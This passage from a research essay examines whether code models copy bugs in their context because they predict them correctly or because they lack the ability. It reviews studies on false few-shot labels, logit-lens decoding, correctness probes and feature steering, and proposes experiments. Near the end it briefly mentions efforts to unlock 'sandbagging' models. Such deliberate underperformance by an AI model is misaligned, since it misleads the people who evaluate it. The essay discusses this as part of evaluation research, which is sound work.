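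In Dinh and colleagues' tests with half-written functions, whether the larger model handled bugs better depended on the measure, because it lost more percentage points than the smaller model but kept a slightly larger share of its pass rate. On buggy-HumanEval, one wrong operator lowered the pass rate of the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model by 51.8 points and that of the 16-billion-parameter model by 64.5. The smaller model kept 5.6 percent of the pass rate it had after correct first lines, and the larger one kept 6.4 percent. On the contest programs, the smaller model lost 33.5 points and kept 11.4 percent of its pass rate, while the larger one lost 41.4 points and kept 16.2 percent. Faults in other functions might give a different pattern.

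Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models examples with false labels before asking them to classify a text. The table shows average accuracy over 14 sets of classification tasks.

| Model | Parameters | After correct examples | After false examples | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 54.2% | 42.0% | 12.2 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 65.5% | 37.4% | 28.1 |
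| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 61.7% | 45.2% | 16.5 |

The gap doesn't grow steadily with size. The three models differ in other ways, and GPT2-XL could fit only 20 examples in its context while the others had up to 40, so the comparison is weak evidence in either direction.

Sun and colleagues compared models from different companies and generations, not different sizes of one model. Their results show that progress since Codex hasn't removed the problem, but not how the problem changes with size. A better test would use several sizes of one model, all trained on the same data. For each size, the experimenter could choose problems that the model solves about 80 percent of the time after clean code, so that every size starts from the same success rate. The experimenter could also count how often each model repeats the particular flaw in the file, since a larger model might make fewer mistakes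 overall but copy that flaw more often.

### Comparing a model's bugs with those in real files

If the correct-prediction reading is right, a model's tendency to copy bugs should grow until it matches the pattern in real files, and then level off. Testing this requires knowing how often programmers who have written some buggy functions go on to write another.

An experimenter could collect files that programmers wrote after the model's training ended and keep those whose first k functions are all buggy. They would count how often the next function also has a bug. Then they would delete that function and have the model write it many times, at temperature 1 so that sampling doesn't distort the model's probabilities. Finally, they would compare the model's bug rate with the programmers'.

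The earlier example with careful and careless authors gives the rates in the first row below. The other rows describe invented models that could fail the test in different ways.

| | No earlier functions | After 1 buggy function | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 22% | 37% | 47% | 49% |
| Model that copies too much | 22% | 45% | 65% | 80% |
| Model with less skill | 37% | 52% | 62% | 64% |

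A model that predicted perfectly would match the programmers' bug rate in every column. The less skilled model's rate is 15 points too high throughout, but it rises with each buggy function exactly as much as the programmers' does, so the model is bad at programming but responds correctly to the context. The model that copies too much starts at the right rate, but its rate rises too much as buggy functions are added. An experimenter who looked only at files with three buggy functions would see both models write too many bugs and might wrongly conclude that both copy too much.

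A model confused by buggy code would also write more bugs than the programmers, and the difference would grow as k increased. To distinguish confusion from copying, the experimenter would have to check whether the extra bugs resemble the ones in the prompt.

Counting the programmers' bugs is the hardest part. Jesse and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both used collections containing only places where someone made a mistake, so their results can't give a bug rate. The count also can't rely on the bugs that people found and fixed. Someone who finds one bug may check the rest of the file, so known bugs could cluster more than bugs in general. A model that copied bugs too often might then appear to predict correctly. Running thorough tests on every function would avoid this, but few real functions come with such tests.

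The experimenter would also need enough files. If the true rate after three buggy functions is about 49 percent, an estimate from 100 files has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and using 400 files reduces that to 2.5.

A narrower test would be easier. The experimenter could collect loops from functions whose description says "from 1 to n", record the probability the model gives to ending the range too early, and group the loops by that probability. Where the model gives the error about a 40 percent chance, about 40 percent of the loops should contain it. The model doesn't have to generate any code, and a person can check each loop by eye.

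Either version is mainly a test for base models. Developers don't want an assistant to write bugs as often as programmers do, so if a post-trained model still matched the bug rates in real files, that would suggest post-training had done little to change this behavior.

### The effect of false examples inside a model

The tests so far examine only the model's outputs. Examining its internals could show whether a model that repeats a flaw had a better answer available. Halawi and colleagues suspected that language models shown false examples have the right answer available but imitate the examples, and they mention Codex users with poorly written code as an example. Their experiments used text classification, though, not programming.

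In a toy version of the task, a model might read "tomato: sport" and "garlic: sport", and then have to label "beet". The false labels were consistent within each prompt, so every vegetable got the same wrong label. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that matched the examples, and after 40 examples it did so twice as often as with no examples. This is evidence of imitation, since confusion would have spread the errors over all the wrong labels.

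A Transformer processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state, and a final step converts the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Halawi and colleagues applied that final step to each earlier layer's hidden state, a method known as the logit lens. This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

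In the early layers, accuracy was similar after correct and false examples. The two then diverged sharply at what the researchers call a critical layer, which in GPT-J fell between layers 13 and 14 for all but two of the datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones. On all but one dataset, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better answers to prompts with false examples than running the whole model did. The researchers call this "overthinking" and found it in all 11 models they tested, including three trained to follow instructions. It didn't seem to depend on model size.

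Most of the damage in GPT-J came from attention heads in the later layers. Switching off those heads raised its accuracy after false examples from 37.4 to 47.6 percent, about as much as removing the later layers entirely. Some of the heads attended to the labels of earlier examples in the same category, such as other vegetables, and made the model more likely to repeat them. The researchers used only the toy task to select the five strongest of these, about 1 percent of all the heads in GPT-J. Removing the five reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9 percent over the 14 real datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy after correct examples. Removing five random heads barely helped. When only half of the labels in the prompt were false, removing the five selected heads reduced the gap by 15 percent.

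These results count against the idea that false examples make a model generally incompetent. A few identifiable parts did much of the copying, and the model gave better answers without them. But stopping GPT-J at layer 16 recovered only about 10 of the 28 points of accuracy it had lost after false examples, leaving it far below the 65.5 percent it reached after correct ones. The right answers were therefore not all available midway through the model. Removing the later layers helped much less in the other two models in the table, raising accuracy after false examples by 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX.

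The right answer after 40 consistent examples is also unclear. Someone who labels every vegetable "sport" may want the next one labelled "sport" too, just as the teacher preparing a debugging exercise wants another bug. Because a label is a single choice and a program requires many, the method would transfer most easily to places like the end of `range(1, n`, where one token determines whether the program works.

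### Reading correctness from hidden states

In a 2025 study, Ribeiro, Devanbu and two colleagues turned the difference between a model's hidden states for correct and incorrect programs into a score. They used this score with four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to pick the one correct program out of four. Their best success rates ranged from 41 to 63 percent, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with about 28 to 31 percent for random choice.

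Part of that success may have come from differences in style rather than correctness, because the correct program was always the benchmark's own reference solution and other language models had written the three incorrect ones. Results on BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, suggest such differences. When the researchers chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, they found the correct one only 5 to 6 percent of the time, far below chance. But style can't explain all of the success, because the score also helped to choose among solutions that a model had generated itself, where no reference solution was present. On HumanEval this improved the models' pass rate by 21.3 percent on average, compared with 17.7 percent for the best existing method.

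Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, checked how much the result depended on the method by varying the way they computed the score, the prompt, the tokens whose hidden states they read and the programs they used to find the difference. No combination worked best everywhere. On BigCodeBench, averaging the hidden states over the whole program gave 71 to 77 percent with one method, and reading only the last token gave 48 to 54 percent. On HumanEval, the last token worked better. When the researchers found the difference on one set of problems and tested it on another, average accuracy on BigCodeBench, where random choice would get 25 percent, fell from 52 percent to 35 or 22 percent, depending on the set.

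They also tried to isolate correctness by making a small change to a correct program so that it failed its tests. On BigCodeBench, a score based on these pairs distinguished the correct program from the altered one in 83.3 percent of new pairs, but it identified the correct program among the original four candidates only 19.6 percent of the time. On HumanEval the figures were 71.6 and 47.6 percent. Detecting one altered operator therefore seems to involve a different signal from judging an independent attempt at a problem. For context matching, the signal from altered programs may be more useful, since the faulty `sum_squares` differs from the correct version in a single place.

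*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tests whether failure can be predicted before the model writes anything. Di Cicco gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 programming problems, read its hidden state at the end of each prompt, and used a simple classifier to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass. The classifier scored 0.881, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, but the classifier still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the part of the signal that length could explain.

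Di Cicco didn't control for difficulty, and the problems ranged from easy to hard, so the classifier may have learned to recognise hard problems. The model failed 266 problems at first and solved only 20 of them in up to four more attempts. Most of the 266 were probably too hard for it, although each retry also put the failed code in the prompt. The capability-limit dispute, however, is about the same problem in two different files, so the difficulty doesn't change.

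Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, built a classifier called AutoProbe that learns which of a model's layers and tokens to use. It classified programs from six code models as secure or insecure with 82 to 91 percent accuracy. Classifiers given only the finished code reached 75 to 86 percent. Much of the information AutoProbe used was therefore available in the program's text, and the model's internal representations added 2 to 10 percentage points. When Vu and colleagues asked the models directly whether their own programs were secure, the models' scores matched what they would have got by calling every program secure.

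### Why a signal isn't an ability

A classifier may predict a bug in `sum_squares` from hidden states that reflect how many bugs the file contains, even if the model has no way of working out the right loop bound. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that classifiers can detect properties that a model doesn't use. The logit lens is somewhat better evidence, because it decodes the hidden states in the same way as the model's own final step.

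Researchers have to change a signal to show that it matters for what the model writes. Tahimic and Cheng (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and basic Python problems. A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers looked for features that were active mainly before correct programs or mainly before incorrect ones.

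Strengthening the best "correct" feature fixed 4.04 percent of the programs that had failed, but broke 14.66 percent of those that had worked. Since the model originally solved 29.9 percent of the problems, the change would fix about 28 programs and break about 44 out of every 1,000. Removing the feature broke 83.6 percent of the working programs, while removing an unrelated feature broke 19.0 percent. But without the "correct" feature, the model often wrote only comments or nothing, so it may need the feature to write any code, not specifically correct code.

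Tahimic and Cheng suggest strengthening the feature only when a second feature predicts an error. They report that this second feature detects incorrect code reliably, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines the share of incorrect programs that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are right. However, about 70 percent of the programs were incorrect, so a detector that flagged every program would score 0.824. On a measure that corrects for this, where guessing scores 0.5, the second feature scored about 0.6. A detector this weak would trigger the strengthening almost every time, including when the model's code was going to work.

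### Strengthening the signal in a flawed file

None of these studies of code compared hidden states in clean and flawed files. An experiment on context matching could combine their methods:

1. Choose problems that the model solves reliably after clean code, and prepare three files for each, with clean, buggy and odd but correct functions.
2. Find a correctness signal using only clean files, by comparing correct programs with versions that contain one small error. Check that the signal also works for other problems and other kinds of error, and that it does better than a classifier that sees only the text.
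3. Have the model write in the buggy file and read the signal just before the token that decides whether the code works. In `sum_squares`, this is the one after `range(1, n`.
4. Strengthen the signal at that point and see whether the model writes `+ 1`. Do the same with a random change of equal size, to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would help.

The experiment should also strengthen the signal while the model writes in the clean and odd files. If the model's code improves by the same amount in all three files, strengthening the signal has made it better at coding in general. If the code improves only in the buggy file, strengthening the signal has probably undone the effect of the bugs. A useful second method would be to remove the attention heads that copy from the buggy functions, as Halawi and colleagues did with false labels. Removing heads is less likely than strengthening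 a signal to supply an answer that the model didn't have.

If the model went back to writing correct code, the capability-limit reading would be hard to maintain for those problems. Under the capability-gap definition, success after "model surgery" counts as proof of ability, and the buggy functions would still have been in the context. The definition doesn't require the model to perform this surgery on itself, so the objection that it couldn't have written the correct code unaided relies on a stricter sense of "could".

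If correct code didn't return, the result would be less informative. The researchers might have found the wrong signal or changed it too little, as happened in several attempts to unlock sandbagging models. The failure would be more informative if the same change could fix the model's occasional mistakes in clean files, because that would show the method works on that model.

The experiment could include the discrimination condition by adding files in which the user wants a bug. If the model had inferred what each user wanted, the signal might differ between the novice's file and the file for testing a bug-finding program, even if the model wrote the same off-by-one error in both.
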